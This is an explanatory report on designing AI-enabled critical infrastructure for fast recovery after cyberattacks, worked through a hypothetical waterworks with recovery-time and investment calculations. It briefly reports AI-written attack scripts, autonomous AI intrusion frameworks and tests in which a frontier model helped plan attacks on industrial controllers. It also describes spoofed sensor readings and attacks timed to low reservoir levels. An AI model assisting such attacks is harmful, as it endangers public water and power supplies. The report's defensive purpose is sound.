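# Resilience and Robustness in AI-Enabled Critical Infrastructure: Fast Recovery after an Attack as a Design Goal

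## What it means to keep an attack out and to recover from one

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger life, security or the economy, such as electricity, drinking water, district heating and transport. Computers open the valves, start the pumps and trip the circuit breakers that these services depend on. Together with their controllers and networks, these computers make up an industrial control system (ICS). An ICS is a type of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or acts on physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office.

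Industrial designers once kept OT isolated from office networks. They have since joined the two because connected plants cost less to maintain and run more efficiently, according to *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2023). The connection also lets an attacker reach a pump remotely. The survey's examples include Stuxnet, malicious software that disrupted a uranium enrichment plant, and an attack on Ukrainian power distribution that caused outages. In Australia, a disgruntled employee took control of 150 sewage pumping stations and over three months released a million litres of untreated sewage into storm drains and local waterways.

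A plant owner can try to keep such an attack from reaching the process, or can prepare to restore service quickly after one hits. Most owners do some of both, but the two aims draw on the same money and the same few engineers. People call these aims robustness and resilience, though neither word has a settled meaning.

### From the level sensor to the office network

In a hypothetical waterworks, a pumping station lifts treated water into a hilltop reservoir that holds up to 12 megalitres (12 million litres). The town below draws 1 megalitre an hour, and the operator keeps the last 3 megalitres in reserve for fighting fires.

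A sensor in the reservoir measures the water level. In the pump house a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the sensor, compares the reading with the level that the engineers have set, and starts or stops the pumps. The water rises or falls, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats with nobody touching it. This is a control loop. It has four parts: the physical process, the sensors, the controller and the actuators, which here are the pump motors. In hourly steps, two lines of arithmetic describe it:

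x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) − d(k) + w(k)

y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the volume in the reservoir at hour k, u(k) is the water the station pumps in over the next hour, d(k) is the town's demand, and w(k) represents small disturbances such as leaks. y(k) is the sensor reading, and v(k) is its error. This is a one-variable case of the model that Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues use for control systems in general, with demand written as a separate term.

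The controller acts on the reading, y, and has no access to the real volume, x. Suppose an attacker holds y at 12 while the pumps are off. The real volume falls by a megalitre an hour, but the controller leaves the pumps off because y matches its target. The survey cites earlier research which found that blocking messages does little to a process already in a steady state, whereas false readings or commands can quickly make it unsafe. A plant can therefore be running without having recovered, so somebody has to check the readings against the actual amount of water.

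The PLC can run the loop alone. A screen in the pump house shows staff the water level and the state of each pump and lets them take over by hand. The central system, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers the same information from every station so one operator in a control room can watch and command them all. The safety system is separate from this chain. It has its own sensors and switches and a single narrow task, such as cutting power to a motor when pressure in the main passes a limit, whatever the PLC commands. The office network, which holds email, billing and maintenance records, is furthest from the pumps. It usually has some link to SCADA because planners want the data and equipment vendors want remote access.

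An attack does different damage at each of these layers. If the office network goes down, the utility cannot send bills. Without SCADA, the operator can no longer see the whole system, but the PLCs keep the pumps running. If a PLC fails, its pumps stop unless someone drives out and runs them by hand. The damage is worst when an attacker tampers with a PLC and disables the safety system, because the attacker can then break equipment that no backup will restore. Designers built safety systems to handle accidents, and Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues warn that such mechanisms cannot recognise deliberate attacks.

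### Where AI components sit

AI components now appear in four roles. A forecasting model predicts tomorrow's demand so the station can fill the reservoir at night on cheap electricity. An anomaly detector learns how level, flow and pump current normally move together; in the notation above, it predicts y and raises an alarm when the reading differs greatly from the prediction. An advisory system, often a language model, summarises alarms and proposes a next step to the operator, who decides. In direct control, a learned model or an AI agent itself sets pump speeds or sends commands to the PLC.

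The roles differ in how directly the model affects the pump. A corrupted forecast leaves the reservoir lower than planned by morning, and an operator has hours to notice. A corrupted adviser has an effect only if a person follows its advice. A corrupted controller moves the equipment at once, within whatever limits the PLC and the safety system enforce. A failed anomaly detector moves no equipment, but it can delay the discovery that the system needs to recover.

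Each component also brings files, data feeds and often an outside supplier into the plant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in May 2025 that the spread of AI through critical national infrastructure "almost certainly" gives adversaries more places to attack. That judgement does not cover how often attackers have used these new openings.

### The performance curve

A performance curve plots how much service a system delivers over time. The curve below shows the example station during an attack that disables most of its pumps. All the numbers are invented.

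```
Water pumped (megalitres an hour)

1.0 |--------+ - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  A  attack blocked
0.9 |        |                   +------------  D  level regained
0.8 |        |                 /
0.7 |        |               /
0.6 |        |             /
0.5 |        |           /
0.4 |        |         /
0.3 |        +-------+                          B  depth of the drop
0.2 |
0.1 |
0.0 +--------+-------+-----------+------------
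             0       4          10   hours after the attack
             |<---- C: time ---->|
```

The dashed line (A) shows output if the attack fails and the station keeps pumping 1 megalitre an hour. If the attack succeeds, output falls by 0.7 megalitres an hour (B), to 0.3. It does not improve for four hours, while staff work out what has happened. They then bring pumps back one at a time, and output levels off ten hours after the attack (C, the time to recover). It reaches only 0.9 megalitres an hour (D, the level regained) because one pump still does not run.

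Robustness concerns A and B: whether the curve drops at all, and how far. Resilience, in the sense of recovery, concerns C and D.

D is easy to neglect, but the reservoir example shows why it matters. Over the first four hours, the station falls short by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 megalitres. Over the next six, the shortfall averages 0.4 megalitres an hour, which adds 2.4. A reservoir that was full at the start holds 12 − 5.2 = 6.8 megalitres at hour ten. The station now looks nearly normal, but declaring the incident closed would be premature because it still pumps a tenth less than the town uses. After another 38 hours, the water will be down to the firefighting reserve.

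Whether the waterworks withstood the attack depends on what the vertical axis measures. The flow of water to the town's taps stays constant through those first ten hours because the reservoir covers the gap, so by that measure the waterworks withstood the attack, even though it lost 70 per cent of its pump output. A claim that a plant is robust or resilient therefore means little until its owner specifies which service is being measured.

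### Two words with several meanings

*Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (Linkov and Kott, 2018) distinguishes robustness from resilience by comparing two systems that initially perform equally well. If both suffer the same unexpected impact, the more robust system is the one that performs better afterwards. If an attack degrades both equally, the more resilient system is the one that has recovered to a higher level of performance after a given period.

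If an attack cuts pumping station A's output from 1.0 to 0.7 megalitres an hour, and an identical attack cuts station B's from 1.0 to 0.3, A is more robust. If both fall to 0.3 in another incident, and six hours later A pumps 0.9 and B pumps 0.5, A is more resilient.

Linkov and Kott reserve the term "robustness" for unexpected conditions, those that strain the designer's assumptions. Any competent designer prepares for ordinary faults, so a station that keeps running through a pump failure described in its manual has met its specification but has not shown robustness in their sense.

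The resilience comparison requires an equal drop, which real attacks seldom cause, so it cannot by itself rank a plant that falls a little and recovers slowly against one that falls far and recovers fast. The answer can also change with T. For example, station A might get hand-operated pumps going within an hour, reach 0.6 and stay there for a day, while station B shows no visible recovery for eight hours and then returns to 1.0. Station A is more resilient at T = 4 hours, but B is more resilient at T = 12 hours. Both answers are valid, so the period must be fixed beforehand, based on what the town can tolerate.

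Resilience also depends on robustness. More extensive damage usually takes longer to repair, and past some point recovery is impossible. Linkov and Kott conclude that a system without robustness "will often fail beyond recovery" and so offers little resilience. At the waterworks, operators can restart a pump that an attack has merely stopped, but if the attack burns out the motor, they have to wait for a new one. A plant designed for fast recovery still needs enough protection to keep the damage repairable.

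Other writers use "robustness" less consistently. Some mean that the attack never gets in, and others mean that the system absorbs the attack and keeps working. Linkov and Kott's own chapter has some of both senses. One passage groups robustness with security and risk as matters of preventing degradation, while the comparison of A and B measures how much performance remains after an impact. The waterworks would buy a better barrier between the office and the pumps for prevention, and a spare pump on separate controls for absorption.

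Resilience has a broad official sense as well as a narrow one. Under the US National Academy of Sciences' definition, which Linkov and Kott quote, a resilient system can prepare for harmful events, absorb them, recover from them and adapt to cope better with the next. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues use the same four verbs for cyber-resilience. Linkov and Kott measure absorption as robustness, so the Academy's definition makes robustness part of resilience. They adopt this broad definition early in their chapter, but later turn to the Oxford dictionary's "capacity to recover quickly from difficulties" and infer from it that an assessment of resilience should begin with a system that is already impaired.

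Machine learning researchers use "robust" in another sense, for a model whose output stays correct when somebody alters its input or when the data drift away from its training data. A demand forecaster is robust in this sense if a few false meter readings barely change its forecast. Software engineering has a similar, older definition. A 1990 standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, quoted by Linkov and Kott, defines robustness as correct operation under "exceptional inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A robust model does not guarantee a robust plant, because an intruder may stop the pumps by another route. A plant may also keep its water flowing with a fragile forecaster if operators can switch the model off.

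Here, *resilience* means the ability to restore a service quickly and fully after an attack has degraded it. *Robustness* means the ability to keep an attack from reaching its target, or to keep the service from degrading when it does, and the two senses are distinguished where the difference matters. Robustness of a model is always written out in full. This definition of resilience is narrower than the official usage, which covers both ideas, because an owner who must choose between a stronger barrier and a tested set of backups needs a separate word for each.

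### Why recovery has gained weight

The technical case for planning recovery is older than the present wave of AI. Some vulnerabilities have no remedy, or none that the owner can afford, and detectors miss some intrusions. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues add that research on industrial systems has concentrated on detecting intruders and offers little on how to respond; most responses are manual or fixed in advance. Hardening stops many attacks, but no owner can count on it to stop them all. Linkov and Kott go further and call hardening systems against identified threats "impossible" short of cutting them off from the internet, which overstates the case.

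Governments now believe that foreign states already have some access to critical infrastructure. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in a June 2026 lecture reported by The Record that adversaries were "prepositioning" throughout British critical infrastructure, meaning that they gain access now to use in a later conflict. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says state-sponsored actors routinely target Australian infrastructure networks, "possibly" to spy or to pre-position. American concern centres on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, indicated preparations for disruption around an invasion of Taiwan. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore tells operators, through its CI Fortify planning programme, to assume that in a conflict attackers "will have some access to the OT network".

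These statements vary in strength. CISA's is a planning assumption, and the Australian one is tentative about motive. Horne spoke of footholds in technology that underpins infrastructure, which need not mean the controllers. The agencies also keep most of their evidence secret. Still, an operator cannot easily rule out that an intruder is already inside a particular plant's systems, and if one is, a stronger outer barrier comes too late.

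The most specific public evidence on AI and controllers is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory published in August 2026 by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). According to the advisory, unnamed attackers were searching the United States for a widely used family of Siemens controllers, including safety controllers, that owners had left reachable from the internet or poorly separated from other networks. The attackers used AI to write scripts that passed for legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies say AI sharply reduces the skill and time needed for such work, though they publish no measurements. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported similar findings from tests in which Anthropic's model Claude could help attackers plan attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities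 use.

The agencies observed reconnaissance, the development of tools, and the reading and writing of data on controllers. The writing is the most worrying, because someone who can change a stored value in a PLC may be able to change what a pump does. The agencies say it may have been for reconnaissance, testing, or positioning for a later attack. They judge the whole pattern to be likely preparation for disrupting infrastructure, but they report no disruption. They mention stopped processes, damaged equipment and safety incidents only as things unauthorised access "could" cause. Their phrase "active threat" is accurate for the intruders' activity but is not a report of harm. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also read the advisory as describing preparation and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

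The advisory is also mostly an argument for prevention. Its leading recommendations are to list the controllers, patch them, take them off the internet, tighten access, harden the settings, and watch for intruders. It includes a clean backup copy as a reference for checking the controllers' firmware. These priorities are surely right for a station whose PLC faces the open internet, since disconnecting it takes little effort and blocks the attack method the agencies describe.

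Reports from the following months show AI-assisted attacks becoming more common, but do not show that they have reached the pumps. At the start of November 2026, British officials had seen a surge in newly found vulnerabilities but not yet a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November, CISA issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), about software in which AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion by themselves. It had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. On 5 December, the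 FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The FBI reported that the campaigns were under way by October and had occurred in several infrastructure sectors worldwide.

The FBI notice covers activity from reconnaissance to data theft, and its technical detail concerns logins, web applications and cloud services, which belong to the office side of a utility. Neither the notice nor CISA's alert describes any effect on a physical process. British officials expected that danger somewhat later. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

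Both CISA and the NCSC find that the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses with familiar techniques, only faster and against more targets. This could be a reason to put all resources into prevention, and Horne's June lecture lends that view some support. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account by RUSI, which hosted the lecture, quotes him complaining that far too many significant incidents remain possible because "the fundamentals are not in place".

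But more attempts alone make a successful attack more likely. If each attempt on a plant has a small chance p of success, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attackers have about a 10 per cent chance with a hundred attempts and a 63 per cent chance with a thousand. If the owner halves p in the meantime, a thousand attempts still give them a 39 per cent chance. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because many rely on the same hole and closing it defeats them all. That kind of prevention is worth buying first. Attackers will still probe the holes that nobody at the plant knows about, and more often than before, so the owner's protection against those is the ability to get the water running again.

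## Setting the recovery target

An owner can only check whether a plant met its recovery target if the target states which service must be restored, how much of it, and by when. If the target is just "quick recovery", a contractor could take a day to get the pumps running and call that quick, and nobody could prove otherwise.

The owner finds those figures by starting with the customers and working back to the computers. The owner first names the critical service and the customers who cannot do without it, and decides how much of it they must get in an emergency. The owner then lists the equipment that delivers that amount and calculates how long the physical process can keep running without it. The owner can set a deadline for each system only after completing these steps.

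### What CI Fortify asks of operators

CI Fortify is the clearest official statement of this goal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched it in October 2025, and CISA modelled a US version on it in May 2026. ASD's version encourages operators to develop the ability to cut vital OT and its supporting systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while the critical service continues, and the ability to rebuild those systems completely and quickly.

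The rebuild matters because isolation can fail. An intruder may have done the damage before the operator disconnected, or left behind something that triggers later. Staff may be unsure whether they have removed the intruder, and the attack may have compromised the routine backups.

CISA plans for isolated operation "for weeks to months" rather than a fixed three months. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency tells operators to assume that attackers have some access to the OT network and that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and service providers will be unreliable. Those two assumptions rule out many ordinary recovery plans. For example, if a plan starts with a call to the vendor's support desk, operators can't predict how long recovery will take.

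Neither version sets a time limit for the rebuild. That is reasonable, since a power grid may have seconds to recover and a reservoir has hours, but the recovery half of CI Fortify cannot be tested until each operator sets its own limit. In its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lets each organisation choose the limit. According to CSF Tools' *CP*, an online copy of the contingency-planning controls, the organisation must be able to return a system to "a known state" within that time. NIST includes this control in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact OT.

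CI Fortify is guidance rather than law, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to become a baseline that is "difficult to ignore post-incident", when regulators, insurers or courts ask what an operator had prepared. Its *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) cites no case of this happening, and the firm sells advice on the subject, but the prediction is plausible.

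Operators can expect limited help calculating their recovery targets. CISA began pilot assessments under CI Fortify in May and gave its regional offices a key role in them. In September its regional staff stopped offering six other free assessments, including the Cyber Resilience Reviews, because of workload, Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. In November a trade group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, gave chief executives similar advice, telling them to prioritise their assets and test recovery, Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*.

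### The service, its customers and the amount

ASD defines a critical service as one that people need to survive, or that supports national security and economic stability. At the example waterworks, the critical services are supplying drinking water and water for fighting fires, while billing can be restored later.

The owner then lists the critical customers, such as hospitals, other utilities and military bases. A power company can use this list to keep a hospital connected while it cuts off a shopping centre. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that energy and transport operators can prioritise some customers over others, but that the water sector "isn't designed to work that way", in Cybersecurity Dive's paraphrase. A hospital shares its water mains with its neighbours and has water only while that part of the network holds pressure. The utility can send tankers to a few sites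 or close valves by hand, but its target for the first hours has to cover the whole town.

The service delivery target sets the amount and quality of service to be delivered. In a July guide to isolating plants, written with international partners, ASD (2026) gives megawatts and power quality as one example and millions of gallons of water a day as another. A water target also needs to specify quality, because a station pumping untreated water at full flow would meet a target based only on volume. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing body, lists both treatment and distribution among the functions that utilities must sustain while disconnected.

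The owner of the example plant sets a target of 1 megalitre of treated water an hour, or 24 megalitres a day, with at least 3 megalitres always left in the reservoir for the fire brigade. If residents cut their use to 0.75 megalitres an hour, the same stored water would last a third longer. But an appeal to save water takes hours to work and depends on phones and the internet, which CISA tells operators not to count on. The owner therefore keeps the full target for the first day and lowers it to 0.75 megalitres an hour for any long isolation that follows.

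To meet the target, the station needs its pumps, electricity, disinfectant dosing, a trustworthy reading of the reservoir level, and either the PLC or enough people to run the pumps by hand. SCADA can stay off while someone is in the pump house. This minimum may be quite different from normal operation, and ASD expects that it could involve manual work.

*Essential Clean-Slate Cyber Recovery Assessment for Time-Critical Processing* (Bodeau, Britton and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, draws the same distinction for large computer systems. Its framework covers rebuilding from bare hardware to a "minimally viable" state and leaves full function for later. It excludes OT for now because whoever restores industrial equipment has to consider safety as well as speed. A minimum state also works as a target for a pumping station, but the time budget has to include safety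 checks.

Most AI components fall outside the minimum. The town can do without a demand forecast or an alarm summary for a while. But if the pumps cannot run without an AI controller, the owner must be able to restore the model within the deadline or install a simpler controller that can take over.

### How long the reservoir lasts

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines the maximum tolerable downtime as the longest outage of a process that its owner is willing to accept. In an office this is a judgement about complaints, idle staff and bad press. NIST's made-up example allows 72 hours without invoice processing and 30 hours without reports. At the waterworks, the reservoir sets the limit:

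T = (V − R) / (d − q)

V is the volume when the attack begins, R the firefighting reserve, d the town's demand and q the rate at which the station can still pump. If an attack stops all production, T = (12 − 3) / (1 − 0) = 9 hours. If the pumps still deliver 0.3 megalitres an hour, as in the attack plotted earlier, T rises to almost 13 hours. The owner plans for a complete stop, so the recovery deadline is nine hours.

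The same reasoning can lead to a recovery target of seconds for a power grid. No repair crew can work that fast, so automatic equipment has to keep the process safe.

The waterworks staff estimate how long each part of their response would take and set it against the falling water level:

| Step | Duration (hours) | Time since pumping stopped (hours) | Water left (megalitres) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
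| Detect the attack | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Decide and isolate | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Restore the equipment | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Check that it works safely | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The plan meets the deadline with half an hour to spare. If detection takes one hour longer, the total rises to 9.5 hours and the water falls to 2.5 megalitres. The taps would still run, so customers would notice nothing, but the utility would fail its requirement and the fire brigade would lose a sixth of its reserve.

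Recovery time counts from when pumping stops, whether or not anybody knows it has stopped. A supplier who promises recovery "within eight hours" of being called may keep that promise and still miss the deadline, because two hours have already passed by the time of the call, which makes the total ten. If the attacker freezes the level reading at 12, even more time may pass before anyone notices the problem and calls.

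Half an hour is also a small margin for a plan that relies on four estimates. If every step takes a tenth longer than estimated, the total is 9.35 hours and the plan fails. Bodeau and colleagues expect one of the main benefits of an assessment to be exposing conflicting assumptions between departments about how long tasks take and who will be available to do them. A control engineer may have allowed four hours for restoration, assuming a network specialist will be there, while the specialist's manager has promised the same person to the office.

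The hour set aside for deciding whether to start recovery also needs protection. The *OT Disaster Recovery Quick Start Guide* by Hoffman and Mashirova (2025), published by the training organisation SANS, ranks incidents on a four-level scale. Operators invoke the disaster recovery process or the emergency response team only at the top level, which requires a major incident across multiple sites and downtime that equals or exceeds the tolerable maximum. An operator who waited for nine hours of actual downtime would start recovering just as the deadline passed. The trigger therefore has to be a forecast, such as "we do not expect to be pumping within four hours", and an incident at a single station has to qualify if a town depends on that station.

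### A deadline for each system

The nine hours apply to the service as a whole, and each computer behind it needs its own recovery time objective (RTO), the longest time allowed for restoring it. NIST explains that the RTO must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because work remains after a system comes back. Office staff have to process the data that piled up, and plant staff have to prove that the equipment is doing what its screen shows. Hoffman and Mashirova count recovery as complete only after engineers have validated the physical operation and loaded current operating values.

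At the waterworks, the checks take 1.5 hours, so the last vital system must be back by hour 7.5. The target is hour 7. Restoration starts at hour 3 and follows a fixed order because the engineers need a clean laptop before they can load the PLC. The owner also sets a recovery point objective (RPO), the maximum allowed age of restored data, for each system.

| System | Back by (hours after pumping stops) | RPO |
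|---|---:|---|
| Engineering laptop with PLC software | 4 | Last approved change |
| PLC program and pump settings | 6 | Last approved change |
| Pump-house screen | 7 | Last approved change |
| SCADA | 72 | One day of records |
| Demand forecaster | 336 (two weeks) | One month |

The last two deadlines depend on staffing and money. The utility estimates that it can staff the pump house around the clock for three days, and that in two weeks without forecasts it would only miss out on some cheap night-time electricity.

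The RPO determines how often staff must make backups. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) recommends basing the frequency on how often the information changes, the type of system, and the risk. A pump's settings may stay the same for a year, so copying them after every approved change protects them better than a nightly backup that nobody checks. The current reservoir level has no useful RPO, because a figure from yesterday's backup would mislead the controller. Somebody has to take a new reading before the pumps restart.

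Unlike a disk failure, an attack can leave tampering in the newest backup, which complicates the RPO. Suppose an intruder altered a pump setting 40 days ago and the utility keeps 30 daily copies. Every copy includes the alteration, so a restoration that meets a one-day RPO would bring it back. The owner should therefore compare the RPO with the age of the newest copy that staff have tested and believe to be clean, and keep some much older copies.

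The recovery target is short enough to write into a contract. After an attack that stops all pumping, the station must be delivering 1 megalitre of treated water an hour again within nine hours, and the reservoir must never fall below 3 megalitres. Staff must do this without vendors, outside telecommunications or the office network.

### How targets go wrong

The most common wording mistake is to set the RTO for a server rather than for the service. The IT department may restore the SCADA server in two hours and report success while the PLC is still down and the reservoir is draining. A service can also stop while its control equipment is undamaged. ASD recounts the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States, where a breach of the IT side led the company to shut down the OT as a precaution. Fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted a week. By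 that account, the outage began with the company's own decision, so a recovery time for damaged pipeline controllers would not have covered it.

Hidden dependencies are harder to find than bad wording. The laptop that loads the PLC may need to check its licence with a server on the office network, and Crowell & Moring report that CISA warns operators about recovery procedures that rely on licensing servers. ASD lists other services that OT often shares with the office, including logins, network addresses, clocks, data storage and the backup system. If a missing licence delays the waterworks by three hours, recovery takes 11.5 hours and the reservoir falls to half a megalitre. NIST advises keeping the engineering software, cables and licences on site, and planning spare parts around the RTO.

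People can be a hidden dependency too. ASD warns that in a crisis operators will compete for the same vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition cited recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. A vendor who can send an engineer to one customer within four hours cannot do so for hundreds at once.

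The nine-hour deadline also assumes a full reservoir. The example station pumps at night, when electricity is cheap, and lets the level fall by day. If the reservoir holds 9 megalitres when the attack begins, the town has six hours before it reaches the reserve, and an 8.5-hour recovery leaves only half a megalitre. A random fault might occur at any level, but an attacker who can read the level can wait for a low one, or corrupt the demand forecast so that the station never fills the reservoir overnight. To rely on an 8.5-hour recovery, the owner must keep at least 11.5 megalitres in the reservoir and give up most of the savings from night pumping. Otherwise the owner has to recover faster, and should derive the deadline from the lowest level that normal operation allows.

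Demand needs the same treatment. The town draws an average of one megalitre an hour, but on a hot evening it draws 1.3, and at that rate even a full reservoir lasts less than seven hours.

Targets copied from natural-disaster plans also fail, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can seek out the backup pumps. Bodeau and colleagues write that a deliberate attacker goes beyond what conventional contingency planning usually addresses, and that an attack on a system's integrity can be expected to affect its hot standby, the duplicate kept running to take over if the system fails. The durations are also wrong. The federal continuity rules that NIST describes require essential functions to resume within 12 hours and continue at an alternate site for up to 30 days. Thirty days is a third of the isolation period in Australia's CI Fortify, and 12 hours is too long for the reservoir.

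An attacker can also strike again during the repair. If the checks at hour 8.5 reveal that the restored PLC has been tampered with, the team has to repeat the restoration and the checks. Recovery then takes 14 hours, but the reservoir is empty after 12. The utility can withstand this if staff start running some pumps by hand at hour 3 and deliver about 0.46 megalitres an hour, a little under half the normal output. That figure belongs in the target alongside the nine hours, because the owner needs it to work out how many pumps need hand controls and how many people must know how to use them.

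Even after a successful recovery, the town is vulnerable to a second attack, because the pumps restart with only 3.5 megalitres in the reservoir, half an hour's supply above the reserve. If the pumps can deliver at most 1.25 megalitres an hour while the town uses 1, refilling takes 34 hours. If an attacker stops them again after 12 hours, the reservoir will hold 6.5 megalitres, and a second 8.5-hour recovery would finish two hours after the water ran out. The owner therefore needs deadlines for both restarting the pumps and refilling the reservoir, and should keep the crew and the hand controls in place until the reservoir is full again.

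## Dividing effort between prevention and recovery

An owner who has set a recovery target still has to decide how much to spend on meeting it and how much on keeping attackers out. A formula for the expected yearly loss puts the two on the same scale:

L = p × (D + c × T)

Here p is the chance of a damaging attack in a given year, D is the harm done at impact, c is the harm from each hour without service, and T is the length of the outage in hours. Prevention lowers p, and faster recovery lowers T. Robustness, in the sense of absorbing an attack, lowers D and c. For example, a motor that trips before it overheats reduces D, and a spare pump that keeps half the water flowing reduces c.

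Suppose p is 0.1, c is $0.2 million an hour and the outage time T is 100 hours. If the attack stops the plant but breaks nothing, D is zero and the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = $2 million a year. Halving either p or T reduces it to $1 million. Halving both reduces it to $0.5 million, so whichever measure the owner buys second saves half as much as the first.

Now suppose the attack also destroys equipment worth $30 million. The expected loss rises to 0.1 × (30 + 20) = $5 million. Halving p reduces it to $2.5 million, but halving T reduces it only to $4 million, because a shorter outage doesn't lower the cost of replacing the equipment.

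In this formula, then, prevention saves at least as much as recovery for the same percentage cut. But the equipment and staff time needed for that cut may cost far more on one side than on the other. Even with $30 million of damage, halving T is better value if it costs less than two-fifths as much as halving p. The difference in cost can be that large. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) gives reliable backups as an example of a fairly cheap measure that would have made an attack much less costly to recover from.

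### When the formula favours one side

Prevention deserves more of the effort when harm is slow or impossible to reverse. A large transformer may take more than a year to replace, and no repair crew can undo a poisoning. Deaths and injuries are also hard to express in dollars, so an owner should first set a minimum standard of protection against them, then use the formula for what remains.

The case for recovery is stronger when attackers are already inside, because a stronger outer barrier cannot stop them. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.1 chance comes from intruders already in the plant's systems and 0.04 from new ones. A barrier that stops half the new intruders lowers p only to 0.08. With no lasting damage, this reduces the expected loss from $2 million to $1.6 million, while halving the outage would reduce it to $1 million. With $30 million of lasting damage, either measure would bring the expected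 loss to $4 million.

Faster recovery also has an advantage when losses grow faster than the length of the outage. A food warehouse can lose power for an hour at little cost, but after two days it has to throw out its stock. If the cost of an outage grows with the square of its length and reaches the same $20 million at 100 hours, halving the outage cuts the cost to a quarter. The expected loss then falls to $0.5 million, compared with $1 million if p is halved instead.

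At the example waterworks, the cost per hour is close to zero until the reservoir falls to the firefighting reserve after nine hours, then jumps. Cutting recovery from 14 hours to 8.5 avoids nearly all the harm. Cutting it to four hours barely lowers the calculated cost further, although it gives the staff a margin for error. An owner should therefore work out how costs rise during an outage before paying for faster recovery.

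Two plans with the same expected loss can also expose the owner to losses of different sizes. In the example without lasting damage, halving p leaves a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million, while halving T leaves a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million. A utility with $12 million in reserve could cover the $10 million loss but not the $20 million one.

### How much to spend

The formula compares measures but does not set a budget. Economists often start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed in 2002. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on economic models, summarises it as a search for the investment with the largest net benefit, meaning the expected loss avoided minus the money spent:

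net benefit = (v − S(z)) × K − z

Here v is the chance of a breach without new spending, S(z) is the chance after spending z, and K is the cost of a breach.

If v = 0.1, K = $20 million and S(z) = v / (1 + z/0.5), with z in millions of dollars, the first $0.5 million of spending halves the chance of a breach and cuts the expected loss by $1 million a year. The next $0.5 million lowers the chance from a half to a third of its original level and cuts the expected loss by only $0.33 million, which is less than it costs. The best budget is $0.5 million, a quarter of the original $2 million expected loss. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss.

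An owner should not assume that percentage always holds. *SECAdvisor* mentions a counterexample and warns that real organisations find the model's parameters hard to estimate. It also reports that the best amount to invest does not always rise with vulnerability. If an old controller is so exposed that hardening barely helps, replacing it may be a better use of the money.

The recommended investment changes more when the model includes an attacker who weighs costs and rewards. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds such an attacker and finds that Gordon and Loeb's model generally recommends too little. In some cases it is rational for the defender to spend up to the full potential loss, and the best policy can jump from "none" to "all in" as vulnerability changes. Other extensions account for time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model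 for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that the original model is static and cannot show when to invest. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, model several periods and find that a new technology could lower the best level of spending.

The original model has no separate term for recovery, but one is easy to add. Let y be the amount spent on recovery, and assume that it shortens the outage in the same way that z lowers the chance of attack. The first $0.5 million of y then halves the length of the outage, just as the first $0.5 million of z halves the chance of attack. The owner chooses z and y to minimise the expected loss plus total spending on both. The table applies this to the cases above.

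| Case | Prevention ($m) | Recovery ($m) | Expected loss that remains ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No lasting damage | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| $30 million of lasting damage | 1.04 | 0.07 | 1.54 |
| No lasting damage, 60% of the risk from intruders already inside | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The zero in the last row refers only to new spending on the outer barrier, not to hunting for the intruders, which would lower p. The assumption of equal costs is unrealistic and made for convenience, but the table shows how far the best split can move even when the price of each measure stays the same.

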